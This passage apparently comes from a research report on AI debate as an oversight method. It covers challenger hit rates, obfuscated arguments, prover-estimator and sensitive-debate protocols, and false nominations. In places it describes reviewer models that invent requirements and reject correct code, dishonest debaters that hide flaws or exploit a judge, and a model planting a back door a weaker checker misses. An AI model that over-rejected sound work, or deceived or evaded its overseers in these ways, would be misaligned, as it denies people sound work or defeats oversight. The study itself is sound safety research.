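The best model matched the human readers, nine undergraduates studying English, on the short stories, but it barely beat a program that always answers "no error" on the longer ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the comparison between short and long stories is still informative.

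The bottom row is for the small model that checks every pair of sentences. Many consistent pairs look contradictory out of context, so the model reported errors in sound stories and picked the wrong sentences in flawed ones. A judge who checked 99,800 random pairs would face the same difficulty with each one.

A model can correctly judge that a story is flawed and still name the wrong place. The best model on the short stories gave the right verdict 74% of the time but scored 0.68. Since half of the stories were flawed, the gap means that it correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentences in about one flawed story in eight. For OpenAI's o1 on the longer stories, the share was about one in six (own arithmetic). In a debate, these would be false nominations against flawed artifacts, and they do not count towards r.

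Letting the models reason for longer rarely helped. OpenAI's o3-mini used about five times as many words of reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its score on the short stories fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Sclar and colleagues observed that reasoning models often kept pursuing a wrong guess. They also point out that checking every possible contradiction in a long story is impractical. The challenger therefore has too many possibilities to check, just as the judge does, and can only do better by having some idea of where to look.

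The checker of Li, Guo and colleagues found 55% of the errors that they planted. This is not quite a hit rate, because the stories averaged five errors each and a challenger needs to find only one. If the checker missed errors independently, it would find at least one in about 98% of such stories. In a story with a single error, r could be no higher than 55%, and lower if the challenger sometimes nominated a false candidate instead. Of the checker's 622 reports, 72 did not match a planted error. If it made as many false reports per story when each story had a single error, about two in five of its candidates would be false (own arithmetic). Some of the 72 may have been correct, though, because a language model wrote the stories and could have introduced other errors.

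The highest hit rate comes from a test on much longer texts. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes NSTAgent, a system that writes novels chapter by chapter while keeping notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. To measure consistency, Wan and Chen had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the stories and report contradictions. They call this model a judge, but it acts as a challenger because it searches the whole text and quotes both passages in each contradiction.

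To check whether this model could still find contradictions in long texts, they inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The second statement was always in the part that the model had to check, roughly the last 10,000 words. The first came just before that part, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter, so up to about 101,000 words separated the two. The model reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them in the right category. In an earlier trial with a weaker model, the detection rate fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

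Wan and Chen caution that the inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous. As a control, they also inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other. The model reported 6 of these pairs (25%) as contradictions of the type under test, compared with 99% of the contradictory pairs, so it could usually tell the two kinds apart. But it reported 79% of the consistent pairs as an error of some kind, usually a shift in style that the insertion itself had caused. The model was good at noticing text that didn't belong, and it never had to notice that two ordinary sentences in a novel were incompatible. The result rules out the worry that a strong model forgets what it read 100,000 words earlier, but it does not show that r is 99% for subtle contradictions.

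When flaws are rare, even a challenger with a mediocre hit rate can save the judge many random checks. For the 500-passage novel, a challenger with the weaker model's 53% hit rate would save about 66,000 checks, and one that found the contradiction only 1% of the time would save more than 1,200 (own arithmetic). But a challenger can do far better than random checking and still miss the flaw half the time.

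### Flaws nobody planted

When flaws occur naturally, researchers have no complete list to check a model's findings against. If a model reports nine contradictions in a novel, they don't know whether the novel has ten or a hundred, so they can only compare the model with other readers or with itself.

Wan and Chen found reason to distrust the raw counts of contradictions. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro read whole stories by an early version of NSTAgent, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 in stories of 50,000 and 9.3 in stories of 100,000. If the count had grown in proportion to length, it would have reached 18.5 at 100,000 words (own arithmetic). Either the longer stories had fewer contradictions per page, or the model listed a smaller share of them.

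Wan and Chen favour the second explanation, that a model reading a very long text can't list every contradiction in it. They therefore had the model read the whole story but report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words. For stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with NSTAgent, this method gave 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words in the 20,000-word stories and 7.2 in the 100,000-word ones, compared with 1.8 and 0.9 for the whole-story method. The size of the difference is only approximate, because the stories came from different versions of the system and the instructions had also changed. But the density no longer halved as the stories grew, as one would expect if the model had been leaving contradictions out.

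A challenger needs only one flaw, so an incomplete list does no harm in a novel full of serious errors. But if a novel has one serious contradiction among many trivial ones, the list may leave out the serious one. Asking the challenger to go through the book 10,000 words at a time should help, though a 100,000-word novel would then take ten passes.

The wording of the task made a large difference too. Wan and Chen ran the same model twice on 20 stories of about 10,000 words, and told it to report only errors that appeared after a marker in the text. In the first run the text had no marker, so the instruction made no sense. In the second, the marker came before the first chapter, so the whole story counted. They checked every reported error by hand. The second run produced nearly three times as many reports, and about the same share of them were real errors. It found about 91% of the confirmed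 errors, compared with about 38% for the first.

Both percentages are too high as hit rates, because the list of confirmed errors included only those that at least one of the runs had found. The overlap gives a better estimate. If the runs found 38% and 91% of the list and together found all of it, both found the same 29% of it. The second run therefore found about 76% of the errors that the first run had found (own arithmetic). Even this is probably too high, since the same model did both runs, and an error that it notices easily would tend to appear in both.

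Different checkers can also disagree widely about similar material. DOME, an older story-writing system, appears in two of these studies. Li, Guo and colleagues' checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, reported about 1.0 errors per 10,000 words in DOME's stories. Wan and Chen, counting in the same way, reported 9.6 when DOME ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.9 when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the gap may be real, since DOME used different language models in the two studies, and some may come from false reports. A low count of natural errors is weak evidence that a story is sound unless someone has also measured how many errors the checker misses.

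Comparison with human readers gives a somewhat firmer figure. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied interactive stories in which a player chooses an action and a model writes what happens next. Three models looked for contradictions at every step. To report one, a model had to identify the earlier fact and the conflicting claim, explain why both could not be true, and note that no event reconciled them. On a sample of 120 stories, the majority verdict agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time.

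Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on contradictory and consistent cases, was 82.0%, so the models must have caught at least 64% of the contradictions that the human readers had marked (own arithmetic). This is a useful lower bound on r for natural flaws, but the models and the human readers may have missed some of the same contradictions. Also, when they agreed that a story contradicted itself, their judgments may have been based on different contradictions.

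These figures all concern fiction, and r may be quite different elsewhere. If the builder's schedule lists each step's dates and workers in a table, a program can search it exhaustively, and r should be close to 1. If the crew limit appears only in a contract, a challenger with the table alone will never find the conflict. In code, unlike in a novel, a challenger can follow the call graph and may be able to run the program to confirm a suspected path. But a path across several files may depend on configuration or data that the challenger can't see.

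### Paying for the search

A capable challenger still needs an incentive to search. Irving and colleagues propose a game in which each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. Suppose a challenger receives one point for a nomination that the judge accepts and nothing otherwise, and that one novel in 100 contains a contradiction. A thorough search with r = 0.8 and s = 0.9 then earns an average of 0.0072 points per novel. If searching loses the challenger more points than that, for example because the developer penalizes long reasoning, the challenger does better by not searching (own arithmetic).

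If a search carries a penalty of c points, it is worthwhile only when the share of flawed artifacts exceeds c/(r × s). For a penalty of 0.05 points, that threshold is 6.9% (own arithmetic). Below it, the challenger stops searching and accidental flaws go unnoticed. Producers who can gain from deliberate flaws then have reason to start adding them again, until searching becomes worthwhile. The share of flawed artifacts would then stay around 6.9% instead of falling to zero.

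Even with unlimited computation, a challenger would learn slowly during training which kinds of search work. With one flawed novel in 100, it would receive a reward in fewer than 1% of debates even if it always searched thoroughly. It could also lose a skill it once had. Irving and colleagues describe a similar risk for debate as a whole, in which the players learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonesty, and then lose when a dishonest strategy reappears.

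Wan and Chen's results suggest that a model allowed to check its work may rarely do so. NSTAgent gives the writing model tools for searching earlier chapters and correcting inconsistencies, with instructions to use them as needed. On stories of 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searched the earlier text and made about one correction for every ten stories, though it reread whole chapters three or four times per story. The model was writing, not debating, so the comparison with a challenger is loose.

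Pay and time also affect how many errors people catch. The two novelists whom Li, Guo and colleagues hired caught few of the planted errors, but they were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 stories in two days. Even at ten hours a day, that leaves six minutes per story (own arithmetic). According to the paper's text, the novelists caught 171 of the 1,000 errors, but its table lists an average of 138.5 each. The larger number may be a combined total, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures reflect haste as well as ability, so neither is a good estimate of what a careful, well-paid reader would find.

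Developers can make searching worthwhile by planting flaws in some artifacts, which also lets them measure r. If one novel in ten contained a contradiction, the thorough challenger would earn ten times as much per novel. Raising the reward for an accepted nomination also encourages searching, but it rewards false nominations on sound artifacts too.

### When the challenger misses what the author missed

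A challenger that searches diligently may still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the artifact. Suppose a model writes a novel with 100 errors, then checks it and repairs the 55 it finds. A challenger with the same 55% hit rate but unrelated weaknesses would find about 25 of the remaining 45, while one that misses exactly the same errors as the model would find none (own arithmetic). A challenger's hit rate on newly planted flaws can therefore be much higher than its hit rate on flaws that survived the model's own check.

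Shared notes can cause the same problem as shared training. In one horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent introduced a Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and later called him Bishop Haldane. The system recorded the new name in its notes, and the following chapters used it. A challenger that compared those chapters with the notes would have found no discrepancy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the change because it read the chapters themselves.

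That model comes from a different developer than GPT-5.6 Luna, but it belongs to the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other writer in the study. Wan and Chen used two writers partly because models may favour the output of their own family. Their experiment does not separate the effect of a shared family from other differences between the writers, so it does not show how many errors a related challenger would overlook.

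Their comparison of two sets of instructions is more encouraging. The same model did both runs, but the better-instructed run found all the confirmed errors that the other missed, which were 62% of the list. So a copy of the author may find much of what the author missed if it is given a different task. Part of the 62% may reflect how poor the first instructions were, and the comparison can't include errors that both runs missed.

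Human readers and models make different mistakes. Sclar and colleagues found that people mostly overlooked details, while models misread characters' motives or treated the magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. People found fewer of the errors than the best models did, but a larger share of the errors they reported were real. A model could therefore produce candidates and a person could choose which to nominate, although this would use some of the human time that nominations are meant to save. Neither a human partner nor a differently trained model will help with an obfuscated argument, where no debater can locate the faulty step.

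## Flaws that neither debater can locate

The stricter rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried in their physics debates reduced the dodging but revealed a problem that the researchers could not fix. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step is wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

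The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long and as easy to upset. Barnes and Christiano drew some honest arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. Less than half of one tree had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the lowest claims, and they thought this was probably unreasonable. If an argument needs 60 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is only 55% (own arithmetic). A dishonest debater can therefore attack an honest argument by saying it probably has a mistake somewhere.

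One debater defends a complicated argument, and the other insists that it contains an error but can't point to it. An honest argument and a dishonest one look almost the same to the judge, because almost every step the judge checks is correct even when the argument is dishonest. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 50 random steps finds it only 5% of the time (own arithmetic).

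### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that no known method can find in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, and offers a primality test and a proof that the test works. The test is a quick calculation that can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

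At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, in about 1,024 rounds (own arithmetic). The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into two narrower ones, and at every stage the honest debater still can't tell which is false. A judge who instead checked random numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 would hit the smaller factor about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts (own arithmetic).

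The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so someone would probably have found any mistake in it. But as far as they could tell, the dishonest side could produce obfuscated arguments without such a difference in difficulty for every physics question they were studying. They add that mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

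They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through it would find a flaw whenever the conclusion was false. The argument must be either short enough for the search to reach a single bad step or robust, meaning that the conclusion is false only if many steps are. For any other argument, nomination is no better than random sampling, because a challenger who can't locate the flaw can only guess. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater has already committed to every step and doesn't know which one is false. The small payments that Barnes and Christiano charged for choosing which claim to pursue don't help either.

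Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, rather than everything in PSPACE. MA is the class of problems whose answers have a proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano also point out that a developer who can check enough random steps doesn't need a clever debate. Both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

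### Hidden in the artifact or in the argument

A quick test settles whether RSA-2048 is prime. A debate about this becomes hard only because the dishonest debater divides an easy question into claims that nobody can answer, which hides the flaw in the argument. A debate about a contradiction in a novel gives the defender less room to do this, because the defender only has to answer the pair of passages that the challenger names. The defender can still obfuscate by answering with a long argument, such as a forty-step chronology of why two dates don't clash.

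The flaw can also be hidden in the artifact itself. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all of a task's logic into one giant Python function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer who wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either. Asking for a different argument won't help, because nobody can follow the code itself. The reviewer would have to ask the programmer to rewrite it as smaller functions with tests.

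A challenger who can't locate a flaw may still be able to prove that it exists. If a program gives the wrong output for some input, the challenger can name that input, and the judge only has to compare the output with the correct one. This proves the program is flawed even if nobody knows which function is at fault. Similarly, a primality test can show that RSA-2048 is composite without finding its factors. Novels rarely allow this kind of proof, although a story set within one year whose chapters add up to 400 days would be an exception.

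The defender may also know where the flaw is when the challenger doesn't. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that their theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model. A challenger who can also see the defender's reasoning or context, he said, should be able to find what the defender knows. He wrote that the guarantee fails if the defender is a stronger or very different model. For example, a model could deliberately leave a back door in a codebase, and a weaker challenger that sees only the finished code might miss it.

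### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the defender to write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The challenger then names one faulty step for the judge to check. This is similar to Bob naming a faulty gate, except that the honest debater has limited computing power and the steps can depend on human judgment. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with T. Obfuscation fails because the challenger can find the faulty step by checking all T steps itself.

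People may disagree about a step, so in another version the defender estimates what share of them would accept it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a model that reviews the research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out a study because of a clear methodological flaw, and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would agree. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

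For the 500-passage novel, the defender would have to write a verdict on each of the 124,750 pairs. At 400 words a pair, the challenger would read about 50 million words to check them (own arithmetic), which a model could do but a person could not. The judge would still read one pair. The hit rate would depend on whether the challenger recognizes a contradiction, instead of on whether it guesses where to look. The same method would take far more computation for a program with 3.5 billion call chains.

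The full argument is often too long even for a model to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a model that answers a question quickly with heuristics it learned in training. Justifying those heuristics in steps a person could check might take as much text as the whole training set. The obvious way to save work is recursion. The defender gives a short argument in steps that only a model can judge, the challenger picks one, and the defender spells out that step alone. If the short argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to spell out, the full version has a million steps, while the recursive debate needs only 2,000 (own arithmetic).

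Recursion brings back the problem of obfuscation. One of the defender's 1,000 short steps may be wrong without either debater knowing which, and the challenger can find it only by spelling out all of them, which takes the million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid.

The same post suggests a way to expose a defender who claims to know what nobody could know. In the factoring debate, the challenger could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the defender where the factors of the product lie. If the copy can't say, the judge has reason to doubt what the defender says about the original number. For this to work, the challenger needs problems that look exactly like the real one to the defender but whose answers the challenger secretly knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, producing such a question is intractable. The copy might also say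 that it doesn't know, and nobody has shown when the judge should hold that answer against the defender.

Developers can run a version of this test for novels by planting contradictions. If a challenger finds most of the contradictions planted in similar novels but none in the novel under debate, that is some evidence that the novel is sound. As with the secret primes, the planted contradictions have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

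### Estimating instead of pointing

Another protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), makes the defender locate the error. The paper calls the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator.

1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for whether the subclaims are true.
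3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains.

In every round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses the same amount if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the human judgment replaces the new probabilities.

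Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, the challenger would have to pick one and would be wrong 99 times in 100. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose estimate is badly off, but since it doesn't know where the flaw is, it will probably pick a true one, whose estimate is off by one percentage point. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point (own arithmetic). The reward is proportional to the error, so the prover gets almost no reward for its obfuscated argument.

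An honest prover faces the opposite problem. If the claim is true, an estimator can wrongly deny it by saying that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each estimate is then off by at most one percentage point, so the honest prover can't identify a large error in any of them either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one is false.

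In the 2025 version of the main theorem, this definition mistakenly used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given that others are true. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, which describe how likely each subclaim is on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof.

The corrected theorem guarantees that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if it has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims, where d is the number of levels in the debate. It also guarantees that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator, with comparable compute, that limits the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so obfuscation gives a dishonest prover no advantage. But an honest prover whose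 only argument is unstable also loses, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones and has to reject both.

For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that its case still holds if any one of them is doubted. If the code is too tangled for anyone to debug, the estimator can give low probabilities and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is too low. The protocol can therefore penalize the giant Python function without anyone finding the bug. It would also penalize a correct function written in the same way if the programmer couldn't produce conclusive tests.

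Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, praised the technical work but did not think it solved the examples that she and Christiano had described. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She saw the hard part as accepting honest arguments with the same structure. Jacob Pfau replied that many people who worried about obfuscation had probably not realized that it threatens only the honest debater's ability to win, and that the result should change their minds.

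Much then depends on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that one exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, because a few errors don't change a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. They leave open whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. For exact claims such as mathematical proofs, the 2026 paper suggests having a computer check the proof and using debate only for the rest.

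The guarantee against dishonest provers also has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion (own arithmetic). The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers, so training would have to find one another way. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they concern what debaters learn in training rather than whether a particular novel is sound.

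### Sensitive claims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last of these limits with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which the challenger again chooses the subclaim. In the paper's example, a defender says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it, and puts the share at two thirds. If at most half of the papers support it, the defender has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the supposedly supportive ones (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4). A challenger who picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, without knowing where the lies are. Eleven independent picks raise the chance above 95% (own arithmetic).

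Suppose the defender claims that 50 out of 99 papers are supportive. A single lie can turn a minority of 49 into a majority. One random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and the challenger has to check all 50 papers to be sure.

Li, Xun and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ because it is equivalent to the stability parameter of prover-estimator debate. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of the defender's answers reverses the conclusion. If every subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1, ρ is the smallest possible total weight across all subclaims.

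With 66 of 99 papers claimed, overturning the majority takes 17 lies. A weight of 1/17 on each claimed paper is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. With 50 claimed, each claimed paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50 (own arithmetic).

The challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the defender's conclusion is false, the subclaims the defender answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the challenger picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The challenger has to understand how the subclaims combine, but it doesn't have to know which are false.

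Before picking, the challenger calculates ρ, and the defender loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the defender breaks down the chosen subclaim, and after d levels a person judges the remaining subclaim. If the defender's original claim is false, each run of the debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a person might have to judge any of 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4 at every level, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a lie, and 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching one (own arithmetic).

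This guarantee covers every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, while in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But the new protocol is just as hard on true claims that are delicate. A defender with 50 supportive papers out of 99 loses under a limit of 4 even if all 50 are sound. Li, Xun and colleagues respond that we should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments but fails if a single one is wrong.

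They also prove that in any protocol of this kind, the number of human judgments must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ. This holds even for a checker that sees the entire tree of claims, has an honest challenger to help it and can question the defender freely. If ρ is at least some fixed value at every branching point, such a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to err with probability at most ε. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, that means at least 58 judgments (own arithmetic). The proof shows that however the checker spreads its judgments, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρᵈ share of them. Reversing the true answers in that block reverses the correct verdict, but the checker rarely examines the block, so it usually gives the same verdict as before.

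Research on judges who question one model with no opponent has found a similar limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves that spot checks suffice for the robust computations that Guan, Kalai and colleagues also studied. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. Li, Xun and colleagues point out that the robustness these spot checks rely on is a special case of a low ρ.

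### Applying the measure to the novel

The measure from Li, Xun and colleagues can be applied to the 500-passage novel, although they do not discuss novels (the application and arithmetic are this report's own). The claim that no two passages contradict each other is true only if all 124,750 subclaims, one for each pair, are true. Reversing any one of them reverses the conclusion, so every pair needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 124,750. If the novel has one contradictory pair, a blind nomination has a 1 in 124,750 chance of finding it.

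Splitting the claim into stages doesn't improve these odds. The defender could keep halving the set of pairs and reach single pairs after 17 levels. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but 2¹⁷ is 131,072, slightly more than the number of pairs. The challenger's 17 choices are the 17 bits needed to name a pair, so they are easy for a challenger who knows where the contradiction is, but one who doesn't has to guess right 17 times in a row.

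The claim that fewer than 1% of pairs are contradictory is much less sensitive. If the defender says that every pair is consistent, at least 1,248 answers must be wrong for the claim to be false. A weight of 1/1,248 on each pair is then enough, and ρ is about 100. As with the papers, ρ depends on the margin. If the defender admits that 0.9% of pairs are contradictory, another 125 such pairs would make the claim false, and ρ rises to about 990.

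If the limit on ρ is 100, a defender could therefore win by claiming that contradictions in the novel are rare, but would lose by claiming that there are none, even if that were true.

### Clues in the text

The lower bound treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can learn about it only by asking questions and cannot use the wording of a claim to guess the answer. But a real challenger can read the novel before picking a pair. Suppose the contradiction concerns one of 40 important objects, each of which appears in 12 passages, and no pair of passages shares more than one of these objects. Only 2,640 pairs then share an object, so a guess among those is about 47 times as likely to succeed as a guess among all pairs (own arithmetic). The models that found half or more of the planted contradictions in stories must have used many such clues.

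Li, Xun and colleagues conclude that protocols will have to go beyond the black box to handle more sensitive claims. In ordinary computing, verifiers gain a great deal from seeing the code of the computation they check. They think it implausible that this would carry over to human judgment, since it would require something like reading the code behind a person's decisions. A challenger that looks for clues in the text doesn't need that kind of access, but it may still fail to find the flaw, just as nobody can read the factors of RSA-2048 off its digits, even though all of them are public.

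It is still unclear how often real artifacts and arguments are like RSA-2048. Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes considers it possible that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims, or that honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. Irving agreed, but said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. One suggestion in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to give one debater more computing time than the other, then switch the advantage and see whether the verdict changes. This would help with a single contradictory pair among 124,750, which a longer search will eventually reach, but not with RSA-2048, where any feasible amount of extra searching would almost certainly find nothing.

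## False nominations

A challenger that can't find a flaw may name one that doesn't exist. It may be guessing, may have misread two passages, or may have learned in training that certain complaints persuade the judge. The defender can answer, but the judge may still accept the nomination and reject a sound artifact. The probability of this outcome is the false-acceptance rate, g.

### Choosing among the judge's mistakes

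Suppose a judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 0.1% of consistent pairs of passages. If the judge checks 20 random pairs from a consistent 500-passage novel, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. But the judge would be wrong about roughly 125 of the novel's 124,750 pairs, and a challenger has to name only one of them to cause a false alarm (own arithmetic).

The judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to performance against a challenger. For a 95% chance that no pair in the novel fools the judge, the error rate would have to be about one in 2.4 million. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. A judge who makes no mistakes on 3,000 random sound pairs probably has an error rate below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 125 misleading pairs in the novel. In a 500-step plan, the same rate would allow up to about 20,700 misleading triples (own arithmetic).

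These figures assume that the judge gets the same pairs wrong every time. If its mistakes were random, every pair would have the same 0.1% chance of fooling it, and the challenger would gain nothing by choosing. Language models' mistakes seem to be mostly consistent. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had three commercial models judge pieces of hardware code five times each. All five answers agreed for 93–94% of the items, and taking the majority answer did not improve accuracy.

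A challenger also has to find a misleading pair, which is easy if it can try its moves on the judge first, as players could in Irving and colleagues' digit game. A challenger without that access can still learn from its rewards which complaints tend to succeed.

A challenger can nominate a false pair without intending to deceive. A pair that looks contradictory to the judge probably looks contradictory to a similar challenger too, so even a sincere search through 124,750 pairs will turn up the misleading ones. Some of these will have an innocent explanation elsewhere in the book, as with Sarah's stolen amulet, but the defender may not find that explanation.

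### Repeated attempts and rare flaws

A challenger allowed many attempts can succeed even with weak false nominations. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33% (own arithmetic). The true figure could be lower if the attempts are similar, since a judge who sees through one will probably see through the rest. It could be higher if the challenger learns from each rejection and improves its next attempt.

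When most artifacts are sound, even a modest g can make most condemnations wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 novels contain a contradiction, and the challenger exposes each contradiction with the probability used earlier, r × s = 0.72. The judge then condemns 72 of the flawed novels. If g is 0.10, the judge also condemns 90 of the 900 sound ones. Only 72 of the 162 condemned novels, or 44%, are flawed.

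The table gives this percentage for other cases, with r × s still at 0.72 (own arithmetic).

| Share of artifacts that are flawed | g = 10% | g = 1% | g = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 7% | 42% | 88% |

Nomination is least reliable in the bottom row, where flaws are rarest, although that is also where it saves the most random checks. With one flawed artifact in 100, g must be below 0.1% for nine in ten condemnations to be right. Raising r × s helps much less than lowering g. Even a perfect challenger and judge, with r × s = 1, would raise the 7% in the bottom left corner only to 9%.

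### Reviewers that reject correct code

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a quarter of the consistent control pairs in Wan and Chen's test as contradictions. Two studies of code review found that many models report nonexistent bugs far more often than they miss real ones.

Mahmud collected 114 hardware modules, each in a correct and a buggy version, and confirmed the labels by simulation. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by language models. Twelve models judged whether each version was correct, seeing one version at a time with its specification. They rejected correct versions 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times, which is 24% of their judgments of correct versions and 4% of their judgments of buggy ones (own arithmetic).

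Models varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Both caught more than 96% of the bugs. If one module in ten were buggy, about 86% of the rejections by Haiku with extended thinking on would be right, compared with 16% of GPT-4.1's (own arithmetic). Newer or larger models were not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of the correct modules.

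Some models misapplied the rules of the hardware language, and others objected to legal but unfashionable constructs. They also invented requirements that were not in the specification, such as rules about timing or how a circuit resets. Nominations give some protection against invented requirements because the challenger has to state the rule that the artifact breaks, and the judge can ask where that rule comes from.

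A reviewer that rejects nearly everything also catches nearly every bug, sometimes for the wrong reason. Mahmud had other models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections, and a person reviewed every explanation the models marked as false. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of the detections. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, labelling 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explaining only 41%. A judge who checks only whether the artifact was flawed would reward this model for many false nominations.

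*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that the wording of the task can make false rejections much more common. Jin and Chen gave five models correct and buggy solutions to over 700 programming tasks and asked whether each solution met its requirements. In one version, the model answered only yes or no, and in another, it also had to explain and fix whatever it rejected.

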